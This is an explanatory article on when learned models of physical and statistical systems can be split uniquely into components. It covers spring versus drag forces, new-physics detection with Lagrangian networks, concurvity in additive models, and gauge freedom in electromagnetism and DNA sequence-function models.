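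A component can be identifiable and still have a misleading name. The magnetic force on a charge is zero when the charge is at rest. When the charge moves, the force acts at right angles to its velocity, so it changes the direction of motion without adding or removing energy. The magnetic force alone therefore doesn't meet Seabourne and Cicirello's requirement that Q removes energy from every moving body, but the magnetic force combined with even a weak drag does.

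Consider a charge with velocity (1, 0), a drag of 0.1 and a magnetic force of 5 to the side. The combined force is Q = (−0.1, 5), and it removes energy at a rate of 0.1. Their form can represent it, for example with

D = [0.1, −5; −5, 251],

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix meets the positivity condition, and −D(1, 0) is (−0.1, 5).

The Lagrangian in their model has no term for a magnetic force, so the whole force of 5 belongs to Q. The uniqueness proof guarantees that every perfect fit assigns it to Q. But a user who deleted the "dissipative" part to simulate motion without friction would also delete the magnetic force. In a uniform magnetic field with no other forces, the charge would travel in a straight line instead of in a circle.

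Zhu and colleagues' more structured model avoids this by giving the magnetic field B its own component:

F = −∇V(x) + B(x) × v − D(v)v,

where D(v) is now a single number. If two sets of components give the same total force, letting v approach zero shows that their potentials have the same slope. The parts along the motion then show that their drags are equal. Finally, the two magnetic forces agree for every v, which is possible only if the two fields are equal.

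In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the learned magnetic field and drag were nearly identical to the true ones. The modeller has to anticipate the magnetic force to get this result.

### Penalising the non-conservative force

Another approach leaves the extra force unrestricted but prefers it to be small. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-learning nonconservative dynamics for new-physics detection*, used this preference to look for unknown influences on a system, such as friction or an unseen planet. Their Neural New-Physics Detector uses a Lagrangian network for a conservative part f_c and an unrestricted network for the remainder f_n, which may also depend on time. If f is the true acceleration, training minimises

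‖f_c + f_n − f‖ + λ‖f_n‖.

The double bars denote an average size over the training samples, computed by averaging the p-th power of the size at each sample and then taking the p-th root. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises the non-conservative part.

Leaving one unit of acceleration unexplained costs 1, while explaining it with f_n costs λ. This suggests that the behaviour changes at λ = 1, and the triangle inequality proves it. Write r = f − f_c for whatever the conservative part doesn't explain. The inequality gives ‖r − f_n‖ + ‖f_n‖ ≥ ‖r‖, and therefore

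- for λ < 1, the loss is at least (1 − λ)‖r − f_n‖ + λ‖r‖, which is smallest when f_n = r;
- for λ > 1, the loss is at least ‖r‖ + (λ − 1)‖f_n‖, which is smallest when f_n = 0.

In both cases, training then finds the f_c that minimizes ‖r‖. The model explains everything when λ is below 1 and leaves r unexplained when λ is above 1. If the smallest possible ‖r‖ is 0.3, the prediction error jumps from 0 to 0.3 as λ passes 1. There is no jump if the system is conservative, so a jump is a sign of a non-conservative force. With a squared error in the loss, the transition is gradual.

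According to the theorem, any λ between 0 and 1 gives the same decomposition. In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that values from about 0.05 to 1 worked. At smaller values, the penalty was too weak and f_n absorbed part of the conservative force. Within the working range, a model of a damped oscillator with acceleration −q − ½q̇ recovered approximately −q for the conservative part and −½q̇ for the remainder. This test compares the components, as well as the predictions, with the truth.

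Liu and colleagues also estimated values for three unknown influences. They found a damping coefficient of 0.018 for a double pendulum (true value 0.02). They used the motion of Uranus in a simplified solar system to estimate Neptune's mass as 0.0052 (true value 0.005) and its orbital radius as 3.004 (true value 3). For two black holes spiralling together, they estimated the coefficient of the force due to gravitational waves as 0.00170 (true value 0.00165).

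These results depended on both the penalty and prior knowledge, which supplied much of the information about the components. With an unrestricted Lagrangian network, Liu and colleagues obtained no meaningful formulas. They therefore supplied the form of each Lagrangian, left only three to five coefficients to learn, and fitted formulas of the correct form to the remainder.

The true non-conservative force also need not be the smallest possible one. Suppose that for each position of Uranus, the data include many positions of Neptune along its orbit. Neptune's average pull at each position of Uranus is a steady force with a potential. Moving this average into f_c makes f_n smaller, so an unrestricted f_c would attribute part of Neptune's pull to the conservative background. Supplying the form of the Sun's gravity largely prevents this.

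The smallest remainder also depends on which states the data contain, and more than one conservative force may be equally close to f. Liu and colleagues note that the sum of two conservative forces, as they define them, may not be conservative. These forces therefore do not form a flat subspace, where the usual squared distance would guarantee a single nearest point.

They count a force as conservative if it follows from any Lagrangian L(q, q̇) that doesn't depend on time, which includes magnetic forces. The same magnetic force therefore belongs to the conservative part in their model and to the dissipative part in Seabourne and Cicirello's. Neither model is wrong by its own definition, but users who compared the two "conservative" parts without checking the definitions would think the models were inconsistent.

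### Can friction come from a Lagrangian?

A force is not conservative just because its equation of motion has a Lagrangian. A classical theorem of Darboux shows that, for a system with one coordinate, every equation of the form q̈ = f has some Lagrangian, at least locally. If that were enough, friction would be conservative too, and the detector would have nothing to detect.

Zhu and colleagues give an example for a body with drag −γv and potential V:

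L = e^(γt/m)(½mv² − V).

This Lagrangian produces exactly the damped motion. Liu and colleagues' definition excludes it because it depends on time. However, drag on a free body of mass 1 also has a Lagrangian that doesn't:

L = v ln|v| − γq.

Lagrange's equation gives q̈/v = −γ, which is the correct motion at every nonzero velocity. The "energy" is v + γq, which stays constant because the body loses speed in proportion to the distance it travels. But the second derivative of L with respect to v is 1/v, which is infinite at rest.

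Liu and colleagues prove that no Lagrangian for linear drag can be twice differentiable at all velocities. A Lagrangian L has energy H = v ∂L/∂v − L, whose slope with respect to v is v ∂²L/∂v². If L is twice differentiable, this slope is zero at v = 0. Because H is conserved, it can depend only on v + γq, which can take any value for a body at rest. The slope of H must therefore be zero everywhere, so H is constant. But then ∂²L/∂v² is zero at every nonzero velocity, and L doesn't determine any acceleration.

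A similar argument applies to a damped spring. All its motions spiral towards the same state of rest, so any continuous conserved quantity must have the same value everywhere.

This answers the objection if the force is known exactly at all velocities, but not if it is known only from a finite set of samples. A smooth Lagrangian can reproduce linear drag exactly outside a strip around v = 0, and the strip can be narrow enough to contain no samples. The training loss would then show no friction for any λ.

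In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 random samples, the damped oscillator produced the expected jump at λ = 1, so their networks didn't find a Lagrangian of this kind. The detector probably worked because ordinary training favours functions without such abrupt changes. When the samples contained only positive velocities, the detector classified constant friction as a conservative force.

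The objection doesn't affect Seabourne and Cicirello's model, because its Lagrangian must have the form ½q̇ᵀMq̇ − V. The objection is also weaker for systems with several coordinates, since many of their equations of motion have no Lagrangian.

### Fixing the energy with noise

The energy function can be even less certain in systems where friction is so strong that inertia doesn't matter. A small particle in a thick liquid, for instance, moves at a velocity proportional to the force on it. Models of such systems often have the form

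dz/dt = −A(z)∇V(z),

where z is the state, V is an energy and A is a positive definite matrix that describes how easily the state moves. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* points out that V can be replaced by φ(V) for any increasing differentiable function φ, if A is divided by the slope φ′(V). The slope of the new energy is φ′(V)∇V, so the two factors cancel.

This can change the height of an energy barrier, not just the units. Suppose that V is 0 in a valley and 2 at the pass leading out of it, so the barrier height is 2. With φ(V) = e^V, the values become 1 and about 7.4, and the height rises to about 6.4. Other choices of φ can make it any positive number. The positions of the valley and the pass stay the same, so the data can determine where the energy is lowest but not how much energy it takes to leave the valley.

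Random motion can remove this freedom. The paper adds noise and a second matrix, W:

dz/dt = −[A + W]∇V + ∇·A + ∇·W + σ × noise,  with A = ½σσᵀ.

The terms ∇·A and ∇·W correct for changes in the two matrices from place to place. W is antisymmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses its sign, and it describes circulating motion that doesn't lower the energy. The strength of the random jitter determines A, so A is no longer free to compensate for a change in V. In the long run, the system visits each state with a probability density ρ proportional to e^(−V), which gives

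V = −log ρ + constant.

If a particle spends e² ≈ 7.4 times as long near one state as near another, V is therefore lower by 2 at the first state. Replacing V with φ(V) would change the predicted proportions of time.

The paper proves that V is unique up to a constant wherever ρ is positive. The split of the average motion into reversible and irreversible parts is also unique. Reversing time leaves the reversible part unchanged and flips the sign of the irreversible part.

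The proof assumes that the system has a single long-run distribution with a smooth density, and that the average motion and the noise vary smoothly and don't grow too fast. The model also allows W to have nonzero entries only next to its diagonal. Without the noise, the correction terms and this restriction on W, the components would not be identifiable.

The resulting V need not be a mechanical potential energy. For a simple particle in a fluid at constant temperature, V is the potential energy divided by the temperature in suitable units. If an outside flow keeps the system moving, V summarises where the system spends its time, which also depends on the flow.

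The paper applies the method to simulated polymer chains in a stretching flow, describing each 300-bead chain with three variables. Models trained from four random starting points learned nearly the same energy. The barrier to stretching rose more than proportionally with flow strength. An earlier type of model without the identifiability guarantee learned inconsistent energies, and its barrier heights showed no clear pattern.

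If the decomposition is unique, separate training runs should agree, but their agreement doesn't rule out an error that all the runs share. The paper's test on a two-variable linear system with a known solution is better evidence against such an error, because the method recovered both the correct long-run distribution and the correct irreversible motion.

Li, Zhu and Li (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven construction of mesoscopic dynamics*, obtain a uniqueness result without noise. Their state is a field u, such as a concentration that varies along a line, and their equation again combines an energy V with a dissipative operator A and a circulating operator W. They assume that A and W don't depend on u. This rules out replacing V with φ(V), because A/φ′(V) would depend on u unless φ′ were constant.

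A constant φ′ only changes the scale. For a positive definite A, they prove that A, W and the slope of the energy are unique up to a single factor λ, which multiplies both operators and divides the slope. The energy may also shift by a constant.

The proof requires a periodic domain, operators that act the same way at every location, and an energy that doesn't split into independent groups of wavelengths. If the energy does split, each group has its own scale factor.

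Li and colleagues tested this on the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how a mixture separates into two phases. When they plotted the learned energy against the true one, the points lay on a straight line, as the theorem predicts.

They also trained a model on the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water and conserves energy, and showed that the learned energy stays constant along the true motions. This is weaker evidence that the component is right, because the equation has infinitely many conserved quantities and a model could have learned one other than energy.

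## What the data must contain

The uniqueness proofs in the previous sections assume that the total force is known at every position and velocity. A real recording covers only the states the body visited, and two pairs of components fit it equally well if their totals agree in those states. A model can therefore learn a wrong potential even if its form has a uniqueness proof.

### Motions that hide a component

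Suppose the body of mass 1 is on the earlier spring, with force −2x, but in thick oil that adds a drag force of −3v. If it starts at x = 1 with velocity −1, its position is x = e^(−t), and its velocity equals −x at every moment. For any function g, adding g(x) to the spring force and subtracting g(−v) from the drag changes the total force by g(x) − g(−v), which is zero whenever v = −x. The first row of the table gives the true components, and the others use g(x) = 2x, 5x and 10 sin x.

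| Spring force | Drag | Total when v = −x | Total at x = 1, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2x | −3v | x | −2 |
| 0 | −v | x | 0 |
| 3x | 2v | x | 3 |
| −2x + 10 sin x | −3v + 10 sin v | x | 6.4 |

All four drag terms are zero at rest, so the condition f(0) = 0 doesn't rule any of them out. The four models reproduce the recording perfectly but predict different motions for a body released from rest at x = 1.

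Other starting conditions lead to nearly the same motion as the one in this example. Released from rest at x = 1, the body follows x = 2e^(−t) − e^(−2t). The sum x + v is then e^(−2t), which decays faster than x, and by t = 5 the velocity is within 0.4% of −x. Recording for longer mostly adds states close to the line v = −x.

In his proof, Gonzalez treats position and velocity as independent because the body passes through the same position at different velocities. A closed orbit shows that this is not enough to identify the spring force and the drag separately. With the original spring force −2x and drag −0.5v, and a motor applying the known force cos t − 0.5 sin t, the body can follow x = cos t and v = −sin t. Then x² + v² = 1, and every position between the two ends occurs with two velocities. But adding x² − ½ to the spring force and v² − ½ to the drag changes the total force by x² +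 v² − 1, which is zero everywhere on the orbit.

At x = 0.6 and v = 0.8, for example, the spring force changes from −1.2 to −1.34 and the drag from −0.4 to −0.26, so the total stays at −1.6. Away from the orbit the totals differ. For a body at rest at x = 0, the true total is 0 and the altered one is −1. Adding x² − 1 to the spring force and v² to the drag instead would keep the drag at zero for a body at rest, so requiring f(0) = 0 doesn't exclude this exchange either.

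Comparing the spring force at two positions requires the same velocity at both. On the circle, the only positions that share a velocity are x and −x. The recording therefore gives the difference between the spring forces at x and −x, but a term such as x² cancels because it is equal at both. On the line v = −x, no two positions share a velocity, so no comparison is possible. Requiring both curves to be odd would remove the ambiguity on the circle but not on the line, where g(x) = 2x is odd.

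A second orbit with radius 2 rules out exchanging x² and v², because the total would change by 3 there. Other exchanges remain possible. For example, adding cos(2πx²/3) to the spring force and subtracting cos(2π(1 − v²)/3) from the drag leaves the total unchanged on both orbits.

Data that fill a connected open region of positions and velocities rule out all of these exchanges, leaving only the constant offset. Each state in such a region lies in a small rectangle contained in the region. Within a rectangle every position occurs with every velocity, so the earlier proof applies and only a constant can move between the components. Neighbouring rectangles overlap, so the constant is the same throughout the region. Therefore g(x) − g(−v) can be zero throughout the region only if g is constant, and x² + v² − 1 cannot be zero throughout it.

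Two separate regions of the data can each have their own offset if they share no positions and no velocities. If a body moves only slowly on the left of a track and only fast on the right, the model can shift a constant force from one component to the other on the right without changing either component on the left.

Systems with several bodies have further special motions. Gonzalez notes that his uniqueness result for two bodies joined by a spring fails if the bodies always move in step. The spring then stays at one length, so the recording shows its force only at that length.

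### Friction that looks like gravity

Liu and colleagues tested incomplete coverage with their detector of non-conservative forces. The system was an oscillator with dry friction,

q̈ = −q − ½ sgn(q̇),

where sgn(q̇) is 1 for positive velocities and −1 for negative ones. They took samples only from a wedge of the position–velocity plane, which covered a fraction α of the full circle of directions. At α = 0.5 the wedge was the upper half of the plane, where all velocities are positive. They set the penalty on the non-conservative part to λ = 10, high enough to switch that part off, so any friction should have appeared as a prediction error.

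The error was almost zero for α up to 0.5, where the detector found no friction, and large above 0.5. When all velocities are positive, friction is a constant force of −½, exactly like a weak gravity, so the Lagrangian ½q̇² − ½q² − ½q reproduces it.

This result is consistent with the argument above. The upper half-plane is a connected open region, and data covering such a region leave an offset undetermined. Here the friction is entirely an offset, and a few samples with negative velocity were enough to reveal it.

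Uneven sampling caused a milder problem. For the oscillator q̈ = −q − ½q̇, Liu and colleagues drew a fraction β of the samples from positive velocities and the rest from negative ones, with λ = 0.5. The root-mean-square difference between each learned component and the true one was close to zero for β = 0.5 and grew as the samples became less balanced.

The likely cause is that the detector favors a small non-conservative part, since these data do contain enough information to find the drag. If 90% of the velocities are positive and their sizes follow a standard Gaussian, the average velocity is about 0.64 and the average drag about −0.32. Wrongly moving a constant force of −0.32 into the conservative part makes the non-conservative part smaller. With balanced samples the average drag is zero, so moving a constant force would not make the non-conservative part smaller.

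### Counting the undetermined directions

Rothenberg's test checks whether the Fisher information matrix G is singular. If it is, the data leave some directions in parameter space undetermined. Wadayama (2026), in *A Differentiable Covariance Calculus for Linear Gaussian Bayesian Networks*, counts these directions as the number of parameters minus the rank of G. Each is a null direction, a vector u with Gu = 0. A small step along u leaves the distribution of the data unchanged to first order.

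For one reading of a + b with noise of variance 1, G is the earlier two-by-two block of ones. Multiplying G by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. G therefore has rank 1, although there are two parameters. Moving along the null direction (1, −1) raises a and lowers b by the same amount, which leaves a + b unchanged. With n readings, the eigenvalues become 2n and 0.

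The same test works for a spring and drag of the form −kx − γv. Raising k by 1 changes the force by −x, and raising γ by 1 changes it by −v, so a sample at (x, v) with noise of variance 1 in the force contributes

[x², xv; xv, v²].

On the line v = −x, this matrix is x² times [1, −1; −1, 1], which has the null direction (1, 1). The recording in oil therefore determines the difference γ − k, which is 1, but not γ or k individually. On the circle, x² and v² both average ½ and xv averages 0, so G is n/2 times the identity matrix and has full rank.

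This model avoids the ambiguity on the circle because it has no quadratic terms to exchange. The ambiguity returns if we add px² to the spring force, qv² to the drag and a constant c to the total. Every point on the circle satisfies x² + v² = 1, so raising p and q by 1 and lowering c by 1 leaves the total unchanged. A model can therefore pass the rank test simply because its formula cannot express the alternatives.

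The test can also fail a parameter that is identifiable. For example, if readings have the mean θ³, every θ gives a different mean. But at θ = 0, a small change in θ has no first-order effect on the mean, so G is zero. For neural networks, the matrix computed from the weights usually has zero eigenvalues even when the learned function is unique. Using the heights of each curve at selected positions and velocities as the parameters is more informative.

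### Small eigenvalues and noise

When an eigenvalue is small but not zero, the data determine the corresponding direction poorly. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimate has a variance of at least 1/(eigenvalue) along that direction. For the earlier instruments that display a + b and a + 1.01b with errors of 0.1, the eigenvalues are about 402 and 0.0025. The standard deviation is therefore at least 0.05 along the first direction and 20 along the second, which gives the earlier figure of 14 for b.

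Wadayama takes standard errors from the inverse of the whole matrix because the inverse accounts for uncertainty in the other parameters. Using only the entry for b would give a standard deviation of 0.07, which is correct only if a is already known.

Correlation between position and velocity has a similar effect on the spring and drag. Suppose both have variance 1 and correlation r. The variance of the estimated stiffness is then

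σ² / (n(1 − r²)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the force. At r = −0.99 it is about 50 times as large as for uncorrelated data, so the same precision takes 50 times as many samples.

The noise is often larger than the quality of the sensors suggests, because many experiments measure only positions and estimate velocities from them. Seabourne and Cicirello filmed their real double pendulum at 90 frames per second and computed velocities from differences between frames. If the angles have independent errors of 0.001 radians, the velocities have errors of about 0.06 radians per second, and accelerations computed by taking differences again would have errors of about 20 radians per second squared. They therefore trained on the observed motion instead of estimated accelerations.

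Retraining on the same data does not remove errors caused by noise. Gonzalez trained 100 models on one recording of a chaotic oscillator, with noise in the external force equal to 10% of its standard deviation. The learned spring curves were almost identical, but they all contained the same small, false oscillations.

Stronger assumptions can replace some of the missing data. In Gonzalez's stick-slip system, the penalty favouring odd curves reduced the error in the friction curve to about a third of its original size. Supplying the correct formula, with only its coefficients unknown, reduces the error to about a ninth of its original size. If the error falls with the square root of the number of readings, matching the formula's accuracy without either assumption would take about 80 times as many readings. These gains depend on the assumptions being correct.

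### Concurvity in additive models

The same problem occurs in generalized additive models, which predict a quantity by adding up curves, one for each input. A model of medical risk might add a curve for age to a curve for blood pressure. People use these models because they can plot each curve and see what that input contributes.

If the inputs depend on each other, the curves may not be unique, which statisticians call concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) traces the concern back to work by Buja and colleagues in 1989. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of curves g₁, …, g_p and a constant c₀, not all zero on the data, with

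c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + g_p(x_p) = 0

for every sample. Adding these curves to a fitted model changes no prediction on the data. The circle is a case of this, with g₁ = x², g₂ = v² and c₀ = −1. Checking the ordinary correlation between the inputs would miss it, because position and velocity are uncorrelated on the circle.

Siems and colleagues tested a similar case. The inputs were a Gaussian random number Z and its absolute value |Z|, and the target was |Z|. The inputs are uncorrelated, but a model can compute the target from either one. After ordinary training, the two learned curves had a correlation of 0.92, so the model had split the effect between the two inputs.

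One time-series example adds a daily pattern to a weekly one, each built from waves. The seventh weekly wave completes seven cycles a week, so it is identical to the first daily wave. The software's default settings avoid this overlap by allowing only three weekly waves, but the resulting model fits the data poorly. With 400 waves for each pattern, the fit improved, but the two curves contained large, rapid oscillations that cancelled when added together. Recording for more weeks would not separate the two patterns, because the waves they share would still be identical.

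As a remedy, Siems and colleagues add a penalty on the average absolute correlation between the fitted curves. In the example with |Z|, the penalty reduced the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. In another test, the target equaled the first of two inputs, and the second had no effect. When the inputs were identical, the penalty made the model use only one of them, but which one depended on the random initial weights. When their correlation was 0.9, the model usually used the correct one.

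The penalty thus selects one decomposition, which is wrong if the true components are correlated. For the body in oil, the true spring force is −2x and the true drag is 3x along the recorded motion, so their correlation is −1. A model could satisfy the penalty by setting either of them to zero. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that methods that decorrelate the components estimate only what remains of an input's direct effect after removing everything the other input can predict.

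Forcing a flexible network to be additive doesn't solve the problem either. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, penalises the combination

F(x, v) − F(x̃, v) − F(x, ṽ) + F(x̃, ṽ),

which is zero for all pairs of states in a rectangle exactly when F is a sum of separate curves. Training takes two recorded states and swaps one coordinate between them. If all the data satisfy v = −x, the swapped states never occurred, and no measurement constrains the force there.

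Pfeuffer and colleagues also prove how far accurate predictions can guarantee accurate components. Let ρ be the maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of one input and any function of the other. If ρ is below 1 and the true relationship is additive, then

squared component error ≤ squared prediction error / (1 − ρ²).

Both errors are averages over the whole population, the components have mean zero, and the prediction error excludes unavoidable noise. To prove the bound, let ε₁ and ε₂ be the sizes of the two component errors. These errors can cancel only to the extent that they are correlated, so the squared prediction error is at least ε₁² − 2ρε₁ε₂ + ε₂². For a given ε₁, this is smallest at ε₂ = ρε₁, where it equals (1 − ρ²)ε₁².

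For independent inputs, ρ is 0 and each component is at least as accurate as the prediction. At ρ = 0.99, a squared prediction error of 0.01 allows a squared component error of up to 0.5. On the circle and the line, ρ is 1, so an accurate prediction does not guarantee accurate components. There is also no guarantee when an image classifier has a separate component for something visible in the image, such as a doctor's mark next to a suspicious mole, because the image component can absorb the effect of the mark.

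The bound applies to error on new data, not training error. Pfeuffer and colleagues point out that a very flexible model can have the same problem on a training set even if the inputs are independent. If no two samples share a position or a velocity, a network could add any value to the spring force at each sampled position and subtract it from the drag at the matching velocity. New samples would combine positions and velocities differently and expose the error. Testing on new data therefore detects this problem, but not a dependence between inputs that the new data share.

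### Designing the experiment

The most useful new data break the relationship between the inputs. A motor that repeats one cycle soon settles the body into one closed orbit, but if the experimenter slowly strengthens the push, the orbit widens and the body passes close to every state in a ring. A push at irregular times takes the body in oil off the line v = −x. Pushing only one of two bodies joined by a spring stretches the spring.

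If the drag is zero at rest, the force measured there comes only from the spring. Suppose 1,000 samples on the line v = −x give γ − k with a standard deviation of 0.003. More samples on that line would never determine k. If the experimenter instead holds the body still at x = 1 and measures the force ten times, with errors of 0.1, the average gives k with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Adding this estimate to the known value of γ − k gives γ almost as precisely.

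Dry friction complicates this measurement because it can hold a body in place against part of the spring force. If friction is equally strong in both directions, averaging the forces at which the body starts to slip each way removes this error. The same problem occurs in robots on a larger scale. Seabourne and Cicirello used industrial robot data whose creators describe behaviour at standstill and low speed as a major challenge, and the uniqueness proof depends on these states.

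The Fisher matrix can help researchers choose between experiments before running them, since it requires only a model and a rough guess at the model's parameters. A good design raises the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. Wadayama notes that such criteria are differentiable with respect to the design, so a computer can adjust an experiment's settings the same way it trains a network.

Even a well-designed experiment determines each curve only over the range it covers. In Gonzalez's chaotic oscillator, the position stayed between about −1.5 and 1.45. Three versions of his method learned nearly the same spring curve inside that range, and it was close to the true one, but their curves differed noticeably outside it.

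## Redundant descriptions and unknown facts

A better experiment can separate a spring force from drag, but no experiment can determine the zero point of the spring's potential energy, because moving it doesn't change any force. Physics has many arbitrary choices like this, and the standard example comes from magnetism.

### The vector potential

Physicists often compute a magnetic field B from another vector function, the vector potential A:

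B = ∇ × A.

The operation ∇×, called the curl, measures how strongly a vector function circulates around each point. The slope of a smooth function χ never circulates, so ∇ × ∇χ = 0. If A′ = A + ∇χ, then

∇ × A′ = ∇ × A + ∇ × ∇χ = B.

A and A′ therefore give the same field for any χ. For a uniform field of strength B along the z-axis, both (0, Bx, 0) and (−By/2, Bx/2, 0) are correct potentials, and they differ by the gradient of χ = −Bxy/2. The first is zero on a whole plane, and the second circles around an axis. A uniform field has no special plane or axis, so these are features of the potentials only.

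A gauge transformation is a map T from components to components that satisfies Φ(T(c)) = Φ(c) for every c. Together, these maps make up the gauge freedom. Fixing the gauge means choosing one member of each set [c] by a stated rule.

When fields change with time, the electric potential φ has to change along with A, from φ to φ − ∂χ/∂t. Mota (2025), in *Is the Lorenz Gauge a Choice?*, examines a common rule for choosing the pair. In units where the speed of light is 1, let

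f = ∇·A + ∂φ/∂t.

A gauge transformation changes f to f − (∂²χ/∂t² − ∇²χ). A χ that makes the new f zero always exists, and setting f = 0 gives A and φ separate, simpler equations. Mota calls this condition "not a law of nature, but a convention". The condition doesn't fix the gauge completely, because any χ that satisfies ∂²χ/∂t² = ∇²χ leaves f at zero.

### Is there a fact to find?

The definition of gauge freedom refers only to predictions. If those predictions are the recorded motions of one body, the definition also covers the constant force that can be shifted between potential and drag. Stopping the wind would show where that force belongs, but no experiment would show the true zero of energy. It therefore helps to ask whether two prediction-equivalent decompositions would still agree in every other experiment someone could perform.

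When two descriptions differ only by a convention, such as where to set the zero of energy, there is no fact about which is correct. Fixing the gauge then just means choosing a convention. For example, two researchers who both set the lowest point of the potential to zero can compare their curves directly.

If another experiment would distinguish the decompositions, the data are missing a fact, such as the drag on a body at rest or the absolute mass of a freely moving body. A gauge-fixing rule still gives a unique answer in this case, but the rule is an assumption about the world and can be wrong. For example, a rule that sets drag to zero at rest is wrong in a steady wind.

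Attribution can be ambiguous even when every outcome is known. Suppose two drugs cause bleeding only when a patient takes both. Doctors who know the outcome for every combination may still disagree about how much of the bleeding is due to the first drug and how much to the interaction. Measuring more outcomes would not help, because the doctors need to decide what "due to" means. They could define it as the average effect of adding the first drug for the patients in one hospital, which has a definite value. Fixing the gauge therefore means choosing which question to answer, and two people who choose different rules can report different numbers without disagreeing about any patient.

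### Borderline cases

Whether a transformation changes any fact can depend on how much of the world it covers. The scale of one body's mass, stiffness and drag is a fact that can be measured by applying a known push. But multiplying every mass and every force by ten, including the push, and adjusting the constants of nature to match would only be a change of units.

Whether something is an arbitrary choice or an unknown fact can also depend on the theory. In Newtonian mechanics, the zero of energy is arbitrary. In general relativity, energy curves space and time, so adding the same energy density to all of empty space would change how the universe expands.

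The vector potential is a harder case. A long coil of wire confines its magnetic field to the inside. The field outside is zero, which is consistent with A = 0 but also with a potential that circles the coil. Aharonov and Bohm predicted in 1959 that electrons passing on both sides of the coil would form an interference pattern that depends on the field inside, and experiments later confirmed this. The pattern depends on the total of A along a closed loop around the coil. Adding ∇χ doesn't change that total, because χ returns to its starting value after a full loop. A still can't be measured at any one point, but the two potentials outside the coil are not gauge-equivalent. A physicist who compared them only by the field outside would have wrongly concluded that the difference between them was redundant.

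Questionnaires provide a borderline case in statistics. Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse generalized spin models of answers to questionnaires*, model answers with equations borrowed from magnetism. With "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" coded as −1, 0 and 1, the simplest model, the Ising model, gives a pair of answers a probability proportional to

exp(h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + Jx₁x₂).

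Here h₁ and h₂ are the biases of the two questions towards agreement, and J is the tendency to answer both alike. The answers could also be coded as 1, 2 and 3. Substituting x = z − 2 gives the same model with the same J, but each bias h becomes h − 2J. If J = 0.5, for example, two biases of zero both become −1. The data haven't changed, so a statement like "this question has no bias" means little unless the codes are also given.

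Armanetti and colleagues prove that adjusting the parameters can offset any shift in the answer codes in the Ising model, and also in the Blume–Capel model, which adds a term in x² for each question. The Blume–Emery–Griffiths model adds terms of the form Kx₁²x₂², which describe people who give extreme answers to many questions. Shifting the codes turns such a term into a sum that includes z₁²z₂, for which the model has no parameter. In this model, the choice of codes affects which patterns of answers are possible, because "extreme" means far from zero and the codes determine which answer is zero. The choice is therefore a hypothesis that data could count against, rather than just a convention.

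### Letters in a DNA sequence

Biologists use similar models to predict a measurable activity from a sequence, such as how tightly a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, study the gauge freedoms of these models. The simplest is additive. For a sequence s with letters s₁ to s_L, it predicts

f(s) = θ₀ + θ₁(s₁) + … + θ_L(s_L).

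DNA has four letters, so for sequences with L positions the model has 4L letter parameters and a constant θ₀, or 1 + 4L parameters in total. Every sequence has exactly one letter at each position, so adding 5 to all four parameters at one position and subtracting 5 from θ₀ changes no prediction. The same kind of shift is possible at every position, which leaves 1 + 3L quantities for the data to determine.

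With two positions, the model has nine parameters and two gauge freedoms, which leaves seven identifiable quantities. The table shows one such model in three gauges. In the zero-sum gauge, the parameters at each position sum to zero. The wild-type gauge measures changes from a natural reference sequence, here CT, and the maximum gauge measures them from the most active sequence, TT.

| Parameters | Zero-sum | Wild-type | Maximum |
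|---|---|---|---|
| Constant θ₀ | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Position 1: A, C, G, T | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −2, 0, 2, 4 | −6, −4, −2, 0 |
| Position 2: A, C, G, T | −1, −1, −1, 3 | −4, −4, −4, 0 | −4, −4, −4, 0 |
| Prediction for GT | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The parameter for G at position 1 is 1, 2 or −2, depending on the gauge. All three values are correct, because G is 1 unit better than the average letter there, 2 better than the natural letter and 2 worse than the best one. T at position 2 has a parameter of 3 in the first gauge and 0 in the others. A reader who took 0 to mean "unimportant" would dismiss a letter whose loss lowers activity by 4 units. Differences between letters at the same position don't depend on the gauge, so G exceeds C by 2 in every column.

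Measuring all 16 possible sequences would not single out one column. Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026) stress in *Gaugefixer* that the ambiguity comes from the form of the model, regardless of the type or amount of data. Their software takes seconds to fix the gauge of models with millions of parameters. The most direct method becomes impractical above about ten thousand parameters, because it stores a matrix whose size grows with the square of that number.

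Models that include pairs of letters have many more gauge freedoms. For an alphabet of α letters, Posfai and colleagues count L freedoms as before and another 2α − 1 for each pair of positions. They fitted such a model to measurements of GB1, a small protein domain that binds to antibodies. The experiment covered nearly all 160,000 ways to fill four positions with the 20 amino acids. The model has 2,481 parameters and 4 + 6 × 39 = 238 gauge freedoms.

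The model scores the natural protein 4.47 above the average variant, on a scale where each unit means a factor of two. In the zero-sum gauge, individual amino acids account for 2.32 of this difference and pairs for the remaining 2.15, so interactions seem to supply almost half of the natural protein's advantage. In the wild-type gauge, every parameter for the natural amino acids and their pairs is zero by definition, so the constant contains the protein's entire score.

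A gauge can also focus on one family of sequences. Posfai and colleagues averaged over variants with leucine or phenylalanine at position 41 and glycine at position 54. Among these, a mutation at position 41 lowers the binding score by 3.39 on average and one at position 54 lowers it by 3.75, but the pair parameter for both is +2.85. Once position 54 has mutated, mutating position 41 lowers the score by only about 0.5 more. The parameter is positive because whichever mutation comes first destroys most of the binding and leaves little for the other to destroy, not because the two mutations help each other.

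The choice of gauge affects predictions only when part of the model is discarded. Posfai and colleagues fixed the gauge in four ways and then deleted all pair parameters, which left four different additive models. Each was the most accurate of the four on the sequences its gauge had averaged over.

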